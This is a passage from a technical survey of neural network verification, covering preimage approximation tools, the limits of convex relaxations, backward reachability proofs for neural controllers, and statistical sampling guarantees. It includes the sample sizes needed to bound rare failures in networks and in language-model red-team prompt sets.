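PREMAP, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, puts more effort into choosing where to split. It can produce either an inner or an outer approximation, as a union of polyhedra that do not overlap. For an inner approximation it repeats three steps:

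1. Compute linear lower bounds on the outputs over the current region. The inputs for which these bounds already satisfy the output condition form a polyhedron inside the preimage.
2. Adjust the slopes α to make this polyhedron as large as possible, using random samples to estimate its volume.
3. If the approximation is still too small, split the region where it misses the most.

For an outer approximation, PREMAP uses upper bounds and makes the polyhedra as small as possible. The samples only guide the search, so each polyhedron is correct whichever samples are drawn. But the coverage figures Zhang and colleagues report are estimated from samples.

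When PREMAP splits on an input, it tries every input and keeps the one that most improves the approximation. This works well with few inputs, because one split can decide several neurons at once. On a small cart-pole problem, splitting on inputs reached the 75% coverage target with three polyhedra, while splitting on neurons needed 106. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, trying every input takes too much memory and time, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead. It picks a neuron that divides the region roughly in half and uses dual variables to pass the new restriction on to the rest of the network.

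These are some of its inner approximations:

| Task | Hidden layers | Input domain | Polyhedra | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 2 inputs | 20 neurons in total | Full square | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS, 3 varying inputs | 1 of 21 | Full domain | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s |
| Cart-pole, 4 inputs | 2 of 64 | Angular velocity −2 to −1 | 25 | 76.6% | 13 s |
| Cart-pole, 4 inputs | 2 of 64 | Angular velocity −2 to 0 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
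| Dubinsrejoin controller | 2 of 256 | One input from −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 75.1% | 183 s |
| Dubinsrejoin controller | 2 of 256 | One input from −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, 784 inputs | 6 of 100 | Pixels change by up to 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| Digits, 784 inputs | 6 of 100 | Pixels change by up to 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| Digits, 784 inputs | 6 of 100 | Pixels change by up to 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

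PREMAP finished the first two tasks in seconds because it allows a small error, whereas the exact algorithm took most of an hour or longer. The number of polyhedra rises steeply for the larger controllers as the target coverage approaches 100%.

INVPROP is faster than PREMAP on the parking task and encloses the preimage a little more tightly. On the controllers, PREMAP does better, even compared with an updated version of INVPROP. For an inner approximation of the Dubinsrejoin preimage, PREMAP reached 76.5% coverage with 20 polyhedra in 13 seconds, while INVPROP reached 44.1% with 295 polyhedra in 361 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's advantage to their choice of splits and suggest combining it with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

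### Few undecided neurons, small domains

PREMAP can handle the digit network's 600 hidden neurons because small changes to the pixels leave most of these neurons clearly on or off. The table also shows that this advantage disappears quickly. When the permitted change rises from 0.06 to 0.07, the volume of the domain grows by tens of orders of magnitude, and the tool goes from covering everything with two polyhedra to covering three quarters with 40.

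The change is even more abrupt when someone can alter a small patch of the image arbitrarily. For a 7 × 7 pixel patch in a corner, PREMAP covered 86% of the preimage in 6 seconds. For an 8 × 7 patch, it ran for 677 seconds, produced 954 polyhedra and covered only 21%. Patches in the centre are harder. The tool covered the whole preimage for 3 × 3 pixels but only 43% for 4 × 4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels affect the output more, which leaves more neurons undecided. Because this limit depends on the domain, a user can't predict it from the size of the network and can find it only by running the tool.

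High coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks when there are many inputs. In one comparison, α,β-CROWN could not decide within its 300-second limit whether a digit's label was stable under pixel changes of up to 0.04. PREMAP covered 100% of the sampled points with two polyhedra in 3 seconds, but this doesn't settle whether the label is stable. In 784 dimensions, a corner of the domain can contain an adversarial example and still be so small that no sample lands in it.

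### Activations chosen for verification

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) starts from networks whose activations are easier to bound, rather than improving the bounds for ReLU. Each neuron's activation is its own learned polynomial, written in Bernstein form. In this form, a polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, and its values lie between the smallest and largest of them.

For instance, the coefficients 0, 1, 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 describe the curve 2z(1 − z). The smallest and largest coefficients bound the curve between 0 and 1, although its peak is ½. Cutting the interval in half gives the coefficients 0, ½, ½ on the left and ½, ½, 0 on the right, which makes the upper bound exact. The new coefficients are averages of the old ones. BernBRS also uses the coefficients to find two parallel lines that enclose each curve. Halving a neuron's range reduces the distance between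 its lines to about a quarter.

The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each defined by a box of inputs and a range for every neuron. It takes the largest ones first and treats each as follows:

1. Compute linear lower and upper bounds on the outputs. If they prove that no input in the region reaches the target set, discard the region. If they prove that every input does, accept it.
2. Otherwise, work backward from the target set and narrow the range of every neuron. This step can go through a neuron only if its curve always rises or always falls over the current range.
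3. If the region is still undecided, split it. The distance between the output bounds is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual neurons, so the algorithm can estimate which split would help most.

When the budget runs out, the bounds divide each undecided region into a part that certainly reaches the target set, a part that certainly does not, and a part that might. A single run therefore gives both an inner and an outer approximation of the preimage.

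When there are many inputs, BernBRS splits many neurons together. A neuron that sums a thousand pixels gets near the ends of its range only if nearly all the pixels take extreme values. For 1,024 inputs, a central interval 9% as wide as the range typically contains the neuron's value over all but about 0.006% of the domain's volume. The algorithm restricts many neurons to such intervals and puts the remaining inputs into thin leftover regions. For p neurons this creates at most 2p + 1 regions, whereas splitting each neuron into three separately would create 3ᵖ. The method raises coverage with little computation, but a leftover region may contain an unsafe input, so a safety proof must check those regions too.

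Albool and Shoukry first ran BernBRS 859 times on random networks with two inputs, and sampling found no errors in the approximations. They then tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits (784 inputs) and of traffic signs and everyday objects (3,072 inputs each), with up to 2.3 million parameters. They chose each target set so that the preimage filled about half of a small box around an image. An outer approximation twice the size of the preimage is therefore the whole box, and excludes none of the inputs in it.

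The results depend on size and on how the networks were trained:

- For a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the inner approximation covered 84.5% of the preimage and the outer one was about 1.2 times its size. This took 6 seconds.
- For an everyday-object network with four layers of 500, the inner approximation covered 47.6% and the outer one was about 1.5 times the true size, after 137 seconds. The training had limited how much each layer could stretch or compress its inputs and had kept every activation increasing.
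- For a network of the same size trained to keep its interval bounds tight, coverage was 1.8% and the outer approximation was almost the whole box.

The last result is surprising because training for tight bounds is a standard way to make networks easier to verify. A likely explanation is that step 2 works on every neuron when all activations are increasing.

For comparison, Albool and Shoukry adapted an earlier method that uses linear bounds and splits only on inputs. In about the same time, it found no inner approximation in any of the 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer approximation was the whole box. This shows that splitting on neurons helps when there are thousands of inputs. The test did not include PREMAP or INVPROP, which support only ReLU networks, so it doesn't show that BernBRS is better than either of them.

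Choosing an architecture for verification also has drawbacks. Users would have to retrain an existing ReLU network or replace it with an imitation, and the guarantee covers only the new network. In the image tests, accuracy was at least 96.6% on digits but as low as 48.2% on everyday objects. A later section examines Albool and Shoukry's use of BernBRS on stand-ins for a simulated robot and a language model.

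### What relaxations cannot express

Better slopes can't make single-neuron relaxation exact. For example, when both inputs range from 0 to 1, Bollig's network for computing the larger of two numbers reduces to x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because x₂ is never negative. The upper line for the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives a bound of 1.5 on the output at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that, for some functions, no network has exact bounds, so switching to another network that computes the same function does not always fix this. More precise relaxations give exact bounds for a larger class of functions of one input. With several inputs, however, even the most precise single-neuron relaxation fails for some convex functions that never decrease and consist of linear pieces, a class that includes the maximum of two numbers.

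Multi-neuron relaxation treats several neurons, or several inputs to a neuron, together. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ gives the correct bound of 1. The upper line did not give this bound because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not the separate limits on each input.

These joint constraints are expensive to compute for a whole network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore select only two or three neurons, using the kind of score that normally decides where to split. They bound combinations of these neurons with a generalized version of INVPROP. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per query:

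| Neurons with joint constraints | Queries solved | Average time for a solved query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 751 s |
| Two or three | 301 | 619 s |
| Nearly all | 94 | 4,622 s |

The tightest bounds gave the worst result because computing them took most of the time. On easy queries, ordinary Marabou was usually faster than the version with a few joint constraints.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, even with unlimited time to compute joint constraints. It shows that completeness can be restored by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network or by dividing the input domain into convex parts. The extra neurons don't help single-neuron relaxation, which also needs the domain divided into more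 parts.

This explains why the tools in this section combine relaxation with splitting.

### When the approximation stays too loose

Suppose a user stops after the single cut in the running example, when the outer approximation covers a quarter of the square. The other three quarters are certified safe, and further work can't invalidate that result. The user doesn't yet know whether any particular input inside the quarter is safe. For example, the quarter contains both (0.5, −0.5), which gives a safe output of 3, and (1, −1), which gives an unsafe output of 6.

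About 28% of the quarter is truly unsafe, compared with 6.9% of the whole square, so a random test there is four times as likely to find a counterexample, which would disprove the property. If testing finds none, the property remains undecided, and the user can split further or give the remaining region to a complete solver.

An engineer who can't wait for an answer may be able to keep the system out of the undecided region or settle for a weaker property. Zhang and colleagues considered a simulated lunar lander that is descending fast and should fire its main engine. In 429 seconds, PREMAP found 120 polyhedra in which the network fires the engine, covering 90% of the specified states. The network may or may not fire it in the other 10%, so the lander still has no safety proof if a crash from any of those states is unacceptable.

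## Proofs for controllers: working backward through repeated decisions

In a neural feedback system, a network repeatedly takes the current state as input, such as a lunar lander's position and velocity, and outputs a control action that helps determine the next state. The lander can crash even if the network gives the right command in one state, so a safety proof has to cover the whole sequence of decisions.

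### Reach and avoid properties

The requirements for a neural feedback system usually refer to a set of starting states and a number of steps T, called the horizon:

- An avoid property requires that no starting state leads into the unsafe set at any step up to T.
- A reach property requires that every starting state leads into a goal set at some step up to T.

A controller with only an avoid property to satisfy can easily succeed by doing nothing, like the vancomycin network that never gives any drug. Adding a reach property rules this out.

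A backward check computes which states lead to a target, which is either the unsafe set or the goal set. For a given controller, these states form the target's backprojection set, the preimage of the target under the whole system, including both the network and the physics.

### An example with one variable

Let the state be a single number x, and let each step add a control u, so that x′ = x + u. The controller is a network with one neuron, u = 0.5 ReLU(x), and every x of at least 9 is unsafe. For positive x, each step multiplies the state by 1.5, so we can work backward by dividing:

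- One step before the unsafe set, 1.5x ≥ 9, so x ≥ 6.
- Two steps before it, 1.5x ≥ 6, so x ≥ 4.

A system that starts below 4 therefore stays safe for at least two steps. One that starts at 5 moves to 7.5 and then to 11.25, which is unsafe.

Now suppose we know only that the control lies between 0 and 6. Some permitted control then leads to the unsafe set in one step whenever x + 6 ≥ 9, so the danger zone grows to x ≥ 3. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) calls this the backward reachable set and recommends it when the controller is unknown or does not exist yet. A state outside it is safe for one step under any permitted controller. For our network, this set is larger than necessary, because states between 3 and 6 are also safe for one step.

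### States that may enter and states that must

Disturbances such as wind make the next state uncertain. Suppose each step also adds an unknown number between −0.3 and 0.3. From x = 6, the system can then move anywhere between 8.7 and 9.3, so it may or may not become unsafe. This gives two backward sets:

| Steps before x ≥ 9 | May enter, under some disturbance | Must enter, under every disturbance |
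|---|---|---|
| One | x ≥ 5.8 | x ≥ 6.2 |
| Two | x ≥ 3.67 | x ≥ 4.33 |

To prove an avoid property, we have to exclude every state that may enter the unsafe set. We therefore need an outer approximation of the "may" set.

If x ≥ 9 were the goal, we could count only on states that must enter it, so proving a reach property requires an inner approximation of the "must" set. Starting at x = 6 would not be enough, because a disturbance could leave the system at 8.7.

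Uncertainty about the network has the same effect as a disturbance. If a verifier can establish only that the control lies between two bounds, an outer approximation has to include every state from which some control within those bounds leads into the target. An inner approximation can include only states from which every such control does.

### Bounding the controller with forward tools

Without a network, a simple change of variables can often turn forward analysis into backward analysis. A network makes this harder because the control depends on the earlier state, which is what we are trying to find. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, a classical approach, compute backward sets on a grid of states, but the grid becomes very large as the number of variables grows. A later section covers learned versions of these methods.

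Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid inverting the network by using tools that bound it forward. For a system with linear dynamics, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and use only the physical limits on the control. Linear programs find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which some permitted control enters the target. These values define a box.
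2. Use linear relaxation over this box to bound the control from below and above.
3. Solve the linear programs again, allowing only controls between those bounds. The new box is an outer approximation of the one-step backprojection set.
4. Use this box as the target for the step before.

In the one-variable example, suppose the state never exceeds 12 and the control limits are 0 and 6. The first box runs from 3 to 12. The neuron is always on in this range, so the bounds are exact and the algorithm returns x ≥ 6.

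If the control limits were 0 and 12, the first box would run from −3 to 12 and the neuron would be undecided. The upper line would then bound the control by 0.4x + 1.2, and the algorithm would return x ≥ 5.57. This set is still a valid outer approximation, but it includes some states from which the network does not enter the unsafe set.

### The obstacle between two paths

Rober, Everett and How tested their method on a simulated ground robot. A network with two layers of ten neurons steers the robot around an obstacle two units wide. The robot starts in a square one unit wide, centred five units to the left of the obstacle's centre. It passes above or below the obstacle depending on where in the square it starts.

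A forward method that encloses all possible positions in one box cannot prove the robot is safe. Once the paths separate, the box has to stretch from the upper path to the lower one, so it covers the obstacle between them. When the researchers moved the starting square up by one unit, every path went above the obstacle and the forward proof succeeded.

Splitting the original square into upper and lower parts would help only if the cut exactly followed the line where the network changes direction, because any piece that crossed this line would have the same problem. The problem comes from using a single convex set, so a forward method that could represent the gap between the paths might succeed.

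The backward method started from the obstacle. Few states lead there, because the controller steers away from it. The outer approximations of these states stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting square in any of the nine steps, which proves that the robot avoids the obstacle for that long. When the researchers deliberately trained a faulty controller, the fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the starting square, so the method did not certify the robot.

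*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) made the method more efficient and extended it to nonlinear dynamics. On the obstacle problem, the backward analysis took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis, which was inconclusive.

They then let the network choose the robot's speed and heading, which makes the motion nonlinear. The proof succeeded again, but the backward sets extended unexpectedly far to the right of the obstacle because of how the network represented angles. Headings of 0 and 2π both point right, and the network was supposed to output values near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it had to output π, which sent the robot left into the obstacle.

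The robot started on the left, so this flaw did not affect the proof. If the angles had run from −π to π instead, the flaw would have been on the left. The backward analysis found this flaw outside the starting region, in an area that a forward analysis from that region would not have examined.

### Shrinking the domain

The first box in the algorithm can be much larger than the true backprojection set, which makes the bounds on the network loose. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) therefore uses the result of the third step as a new domain for the second step and repeats the two steps.

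In the one-variable example with loose control limits, the first round gives x ≥ 5.57. Between 5.57 and 12 the neuron is always on, so the second round gives the exact answer, x ≥ 6. Each round's set lies inside the previous one and still contains the true backprojection set, so the user can stop at any time.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polyhedra whose sides are derived from the sides of the target. On a system with position and velocity, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons, DRIP reduced the error at the final step by a factor of 371 compared with the original method, and both took about 0.3 seconds. The error is the excess area of the outer approximation divided by the area of the true set. With boxes, the results stopped improving after five rounds, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement.

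The number of sides on the polyhedra can grow in proportion to nᵀ over T steps with n rounds each. The number of corners, which the most accurate version of DRIP must list, can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Everett and colleagues did not find this growth a problem on their two-variable systems. For larger systems, they suggest enclosing the polyhedra in simpler sets, which would lose some accuracy.

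### Proofs without a time limit

A backward proof normally covers a fixed number of steps, but sometimes a single step is enough to prove safety for all time. To enter the unsafe set from outside, the system must take a step from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the one-step backprojection set lies inside the unsafe set, no such step exists.

If we reverse the sign of the controller in the one-variable example, so that u = −0.5 ReLU(x), each step halves a positive state. To reach x ≥ 9 in one step, a state must be at least 18, which is already unsafe, so no state below 9 can ever become unsafe. This argument fails for the original controller because the set of states that reach x ≥ 9 in one step, x ≥ 6, includes safe states. Under that controller, every positive starting state eventually becomes unsafe. The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues extends from one dose to any number of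 doses in the same way as the proof for the reversed controller.

Everett and colleagues used this argument for the ground robot. After 15 rounds of DRIP, the outer approximation of the one-step set lay inside the obstacle. This proves that a robot starting outside the obstacle never hits it, as long as the robot stays in the operating region used for the analysis.

Rober and colleagues obtained a similar result for a linearized quadrotor model with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its controller had two layers of 20 neurons. The main difficulty was dividing the states into pieces small enough to give tight bounds. Dividing each variable's range into five gave 15,625 pieces, and the analysis took 3,796 seconds. Improving the software and skipping unnecessary linear programs reduced this to 1,365 seconds.

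The researchers then used random samples to estimate where the true backprojection set was and divided only the regions that made the outer approximation too large. As in PREMAP, the samples only guide the division. With 750 pieces, the proof took 28 seconds.

The proof does not rule out every collision, however. The researchers defined the unsafe set as a box in all six variables, which includes only speeds of up to 1 along each axis. A quadrotor that flew through the obstacle faster than that would not be in the unsafe set.

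### Why the error grows

Enclosing each backward set in a box introduces errors that can accumulate even when the network and the dynamics are exact. If a system's state rotates by 45° about the origin at every step and the target is a square centred there, the true set one step back is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest box around it has twice its area. Two steps back, the true set is the original square again. But an algorithm that continues from the box rotates it and encloses it in a new box, which has four times the true area. After ten steps, the box's area is 1,024 times the true area.

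Researchers call a calculation "concrete" if it encloses the set after every step, and "symbolic" if it keeps the equations for several steps and encloses only the final set. In the rotating example, a two-step symbolic calculation returns exactly the original square. On the position-and-velocity system, Rober and colleagues compared a version that considers one step at a time with one that includes the constraints from all later steps. After five steps, the excess area was 24.5 times the area of the best possible box with the first version and 4.7 times with the second.

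Symbolic calculations require a lot of computation over long horizons because each step adds another copy of the network and the dynamics. Many tools therefore combine symbolic and concrete calculations. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a forward method for nonlinear systems, first runs a quick concrete analysis to find the range of every variable. It then uses these ranges to compute tighter bounds across several steps.

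*Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) compares methods of forward analysis on three systems. Dividing the starting set worked for a two-variable system in 21 seconds and a three-variable ground robot in 540 seconds, but failed for a six-variable quadrotor. A purely symbolic method verified only the two-variable system. Rober's own method does extra computation only where needed to show that the safety constraints hold, and limits the length of each symbolic calculation. It verified all three systems, in 3, 9 and 32 seconds.

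Having many state variables is a separate problem. Cutting each variable's range into five gives 25 pieces for two variables, but nearly ten million for ten. Nonlinear dynamics also add error, because the verifier encloses curves between straight segments. More segments give a tighter enclosure but usually require more on-or-off variables in the solver. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses backward sets to train controllers instead of only checking them afterward. It lists scaling to many variables and long horizons as a remaining limitation.

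Albool and Shoukry handled a system with 17 state variables by simplifying its dynamics. They replaced the dynamics of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a linear approximation along recorded trajectories, then merged each linear step with a controller that had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Twenty steps formed a single 40-layer network, which BernBRS could analyse without enclosing the set after each step.

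The tool searched boxes around states recorded before five falls for states that lead to the target, a forward or backward tilt of at least one radian. In the linear model, every state in the inner approximation is certain to reach that tilt, and every state outside the outer approximation is certain not to. Neither result is guaranteed to hold in the original simulator.

### Nonlinear systems and goals

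*The FaBRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, covers nonlinear dynamics and both reach and avoid properties. An earlier paper on the approach, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), states that no scalable algorithm can solve the backward problem directly. FaBRIC therefore uses approximations.

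To compute an outer approximation, FaBRIC encloses the nonlinear dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds. It encodes these bounds and the network in a mixed-integer program, then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. These values define a box that becomes the new domain, and the algorithm repeats, as in DRIP. FaBRIC needs no separate limits on the control, and it can encode several steps together.

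Inner approximations require a different method, because every state in them must reach the goal. FaBRIC proposes a box inside the outer approximation and runs a forward analysis from it. If the forward set lies entirely inside the goal, the box is a proved inner approximation. There are three ways to search for a good box:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its centre, by a different amount for each variable, until the forward analysis succeeds. It often needs many forward analyses and cannot move the centre.
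- CRISP samples states and keeps those that reach the goal. It then looks for the largest box inside the convex hull of these samples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that fail. It is meant for sets with holes or dents, but each failed sample adds on-or-off variables to the search.

CRISP and CLEAN can propose a box that contains bad states between the samples, so the final forward analysis is essential.

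### Joining forward and backward steps

FaBRIC divides the horizon into F forward steps from the starting states and B backward steps from the target. To prove an avoid property, it checks that no forward set intersects the unsafe set and that the last forward set doesn't intersect the outer approximation for any of the B backward steps. To prove a reach property, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal.

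In the original one-variable example without disturbances, suppose the system starts between 1 and 1.5. After two forward steps, the state is between 2.25 and 3.375. The two-step backprojection set of x ≥ 9 is x ≥ 4. These ranges don't overlap, so the system stays safe for at least four steps.

Akinwande and colleagues run at least three quarters of the steps forward. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one because its optimization problem contains the forward equations. Reach properties add more computation because certifying the inner boxes requires repeated forward analyses. They leave finding the best split between forward and backward steps to future work.

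They tested FaBRIC on three systems from a verification competition, which a later section covers, with three network sizes for each. TORA is a cart with an actuator, the unicycle is a simplified car, and the attitude system is a simplified model of an aircraft's orientation. In the table, the times cover the range across the three network sizes:

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid |
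|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 150 to 600 | 2 s | 15 + 5 | 2 to 3 s | 10 to 17 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 250 to 1,000 | 10 s | 47 + 3 | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 261 to 385 s | 260 to 409 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 96 to 384 | 1 s | 8 + 2 | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 7,350 to 10,659 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

One forward run checks both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. FaBRIC's two runs together are 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle, but they take about eight times as long on TORA and about twice as long on attitude control. Backward steps therefore don't always save time, although they do on attitude control if only the avoid property is required.

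The number of neurons is again a poor predictor of difficulty. The attitude networks are the smallest, but their proofs took the longest and covered only one second. Quadrupling their neurons increased the forward time by 3%. TORA and the unicycle have the same number of state variables, yet the unicycle took hundreds of times as long. The unicycle's horizon has more steps, and its dynamics multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading.

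### How tight the backward sets are

Akinwande and colleagues also tested the backward methods alone, over five steps. For outer approximations, they compared FaBRIC's method with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, and limited each solver call to 900 seconds. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit on the two harder systems. A solver that stops early can still return a valid bound, but a looser one.

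On attitude control, HyBReach-MILP took more than 30 minutes and returned a set that filled 63% of the operating domain, while FaBRIC's method took 10 to 20 minutes and returned one that filled 0.02%. FaBRIC's set still has about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe box, compared with 1.6 times for TORA. Without the true volumes, we can't tell how much of the difference between these ratios is error and how much comes from the systems themselves.

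For inner approximations, CRISP was compared with BURNS, the only earlier tool for nonlinear neural feedback systems. Each solver call was limited to 600 seconds, with another 300 seconds allowed for forward analyses. On TORA, BURNS found boxes up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's but took at least about four times as long. BURNS found no usable box for the unicycle or attitude control, even with up to 50 million samples. In six dimensions, that many samples amount to a grid with only about 19 points along each axis.

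CRISP found a certified box in every case. For attitude control, it took about an hour and a half, and the box had only 0.07% of the goal's volume. SHARP took about five hours to find a smaller one. Small inner boxes make reach properties harder to prove because the whole forward set has to fit inside the box. This is another reason to keep the backward part short.

The proofs for the complete horizons also cover only small sets of starting states. The unicycle's starting positions vary by 0.05 in each direction, and its heading and speed by 0.01. The disturbance changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method works under strong disturbances.

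The unicycle's published specification is also inconsistent, because its operating domain includes only speeds from −1 to 1 but the car starts at about 1.5. If this is not a misprint, the backward analysis could miss faster states that lead to the obstacle, and the avoid proof would not cover them.

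## Statistical evidence: what samples can certify

Unlike the proofs in the previous sections, sampling doesn't require the network's weights or, for controllers, a model of the physics. A tester runs the system on random inputs, or from random starting states, and counts the violations. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends this approach for regulating AI because it works on systems whose insides nobody can inspect and scales to large modern models. A test that finds no violations supports a precise statement about how common they are, but it doesn't prove that every input is safe.

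### What "high confidence" means

A statistical guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of cases violate the property". The fraction is weighted by the sampling distribution, so cases that the sampler produces more often count for more. The confidence is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the guarantee is correct, and is unrelated to the confidence score a classifier attaches to its answer.

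To derive the number of samples, suppose the true violation rate is above ε. Each sample is then clean with a probability below 1 − ε, so n independent samples are all clean with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To limit the chance of being misled to δ, we need

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.001, this zero-failure rule requires 6,905 samples with no violations. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one violation needs about 9,230. The formula does not include the number of inputs or neurons, so 6,905 samples are enough whether the network is a small controller or has billions of weights.

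Passing the test doesn't mean that the network is 99.9% likely to be safe. A network that violates the property in one case in 10,000 passes about half the time. When it passes, the guarantee is still correct, because the network's violation rate is below one in 1,000.

In the running example, 6.9% of the square is unsafe, and 64 uniformly random points have about a 1% chance of all being safe. If the limit is raised from 4 to 5.9, it takes about 40,000 random points to have a 99.9% chance of finding a violation. On the upper half of the square, where the property holds, evaluating five corners proved it for every point. A million random samples there with no violations would show only, with 99.9% confidence, that at most about seven millionths of the area is unsafe.

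*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports both test results and proved bounds for networks that decide how much power each generator in a grid should supply. For a grid with 793 connection points, the largest violation of a generator's power limit in 5,000 test scenarios was 0.00, in the standard units of power engineering. By the zero-failure rule, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.14% of such scenarios cause a noticeable violation. A verifier could prove only that no violation exceeds 38.86. The true worst case is somewhere between these two values, since the test may have missed it and the bound may be loose. When the researchers trained a network to keep its bounds tight, the proved bound fell to 4.11 and the test result stayed at 0.00.

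The two results also cover different cases. In the test scenarios, demand at different places tended to rise and fall together. The proof covers every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, including ones the sampler would almost never produce.

### Very low failure rates

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the zero-failure rule to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful answers. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets reviewed has 2,100. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.57%. This assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, and the rate applies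 only to prompts like those in the set, which may differ from what users type.

Some methods estimate rare behaviour in language models more efficiently, for example by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) states that existing estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy and proposes bounds with such a guarantee.

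For safety-critical systems, the target failure rate can be far lower. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion clean runs. They reduce this number by combining sampling with proof. If a proof covers all inputs except a region that has probability w in actual use, the tester has to sample only inside that region, and the number of runs falls by a factor of 1/w. Three million runs are enough if w is one in 1,000, and 3,000 are enough if w is one in a million.

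Their tool, DiSE, does this for ordinary programs with whole-number inputs. In one test, a program had to flag unusually high loads, which occurred about 0.7% of the time. DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate was above or below a threshold, however close the threshold was. Sampling alone could not decide within 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. For events that occurred more than about 1% of the time, sampling alone was more efficient.

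The same division should work for neural networks, with random tests run only inside an outer approximation of the unsafe preimage. But w is the probability that a real input falls in the undecided region, not the region's volume, so the calculation requires knowing how inputs are distributed. Ray and Thakkar assume that this distribution is known exactly.

### From a failure rate to a map

An engineer who knows only a network's failure rate doesn't know which inputs to avoid. Listing all safe or unsafe regions exactly is #P-hard, so researchers have looked for lists that are nearly correct with high probability.

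The first such method was ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, built on a statistical result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. It samples the whole input domain and accepts it as safe if every sample is safe. If the samples are mixed, it cuts the domain in half and repeats the test on each part, until the parts reach a minimum size. (The ε in the name is this minimum size, not a violation rate.)

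Testing more boxes raises the chance of wrongly accepting one, so the method takes more samples per box as the expected number of boxes grows. For up to 10,000 boxes, about 3,250 samples per box are enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that every accepted box is at least 99.5% safe. For φ₂ on one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the domain in 27 seconds. A million samples gave an estimated safe share of 99.25% of the domain. On another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe accepted the entire domain as a single box, and a formal verifier then proved that the network had no violations there.

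### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe can return thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret and can exhaust a computer's memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, developed RF-ProVe to find fewer and larger ones. It approximates the preimage of a target set as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs, run the network on them, and label each input according to whether its output is in the target set.
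2. Train many randomised decision trees on these labels. Each tree repeatedly splits the inputs with questions such as "is x₁ greater than 0.3?", so each of its final groups occupies a box. The experiments allow at most five questions in a row.
3. Keep the boxes that contain only inputs from the preimage.
4. Draw fresh samples inside each of these boxes and discard the box if any sample falls outside the preimage. The zero-failure rule sets the number of samples. For a box that is at least 99.5% correct with 99.9% confidence, it is 1,379.
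5. Remove any box that lies inside another, estimate the coverage from new samples, and stop once it reaches the target.

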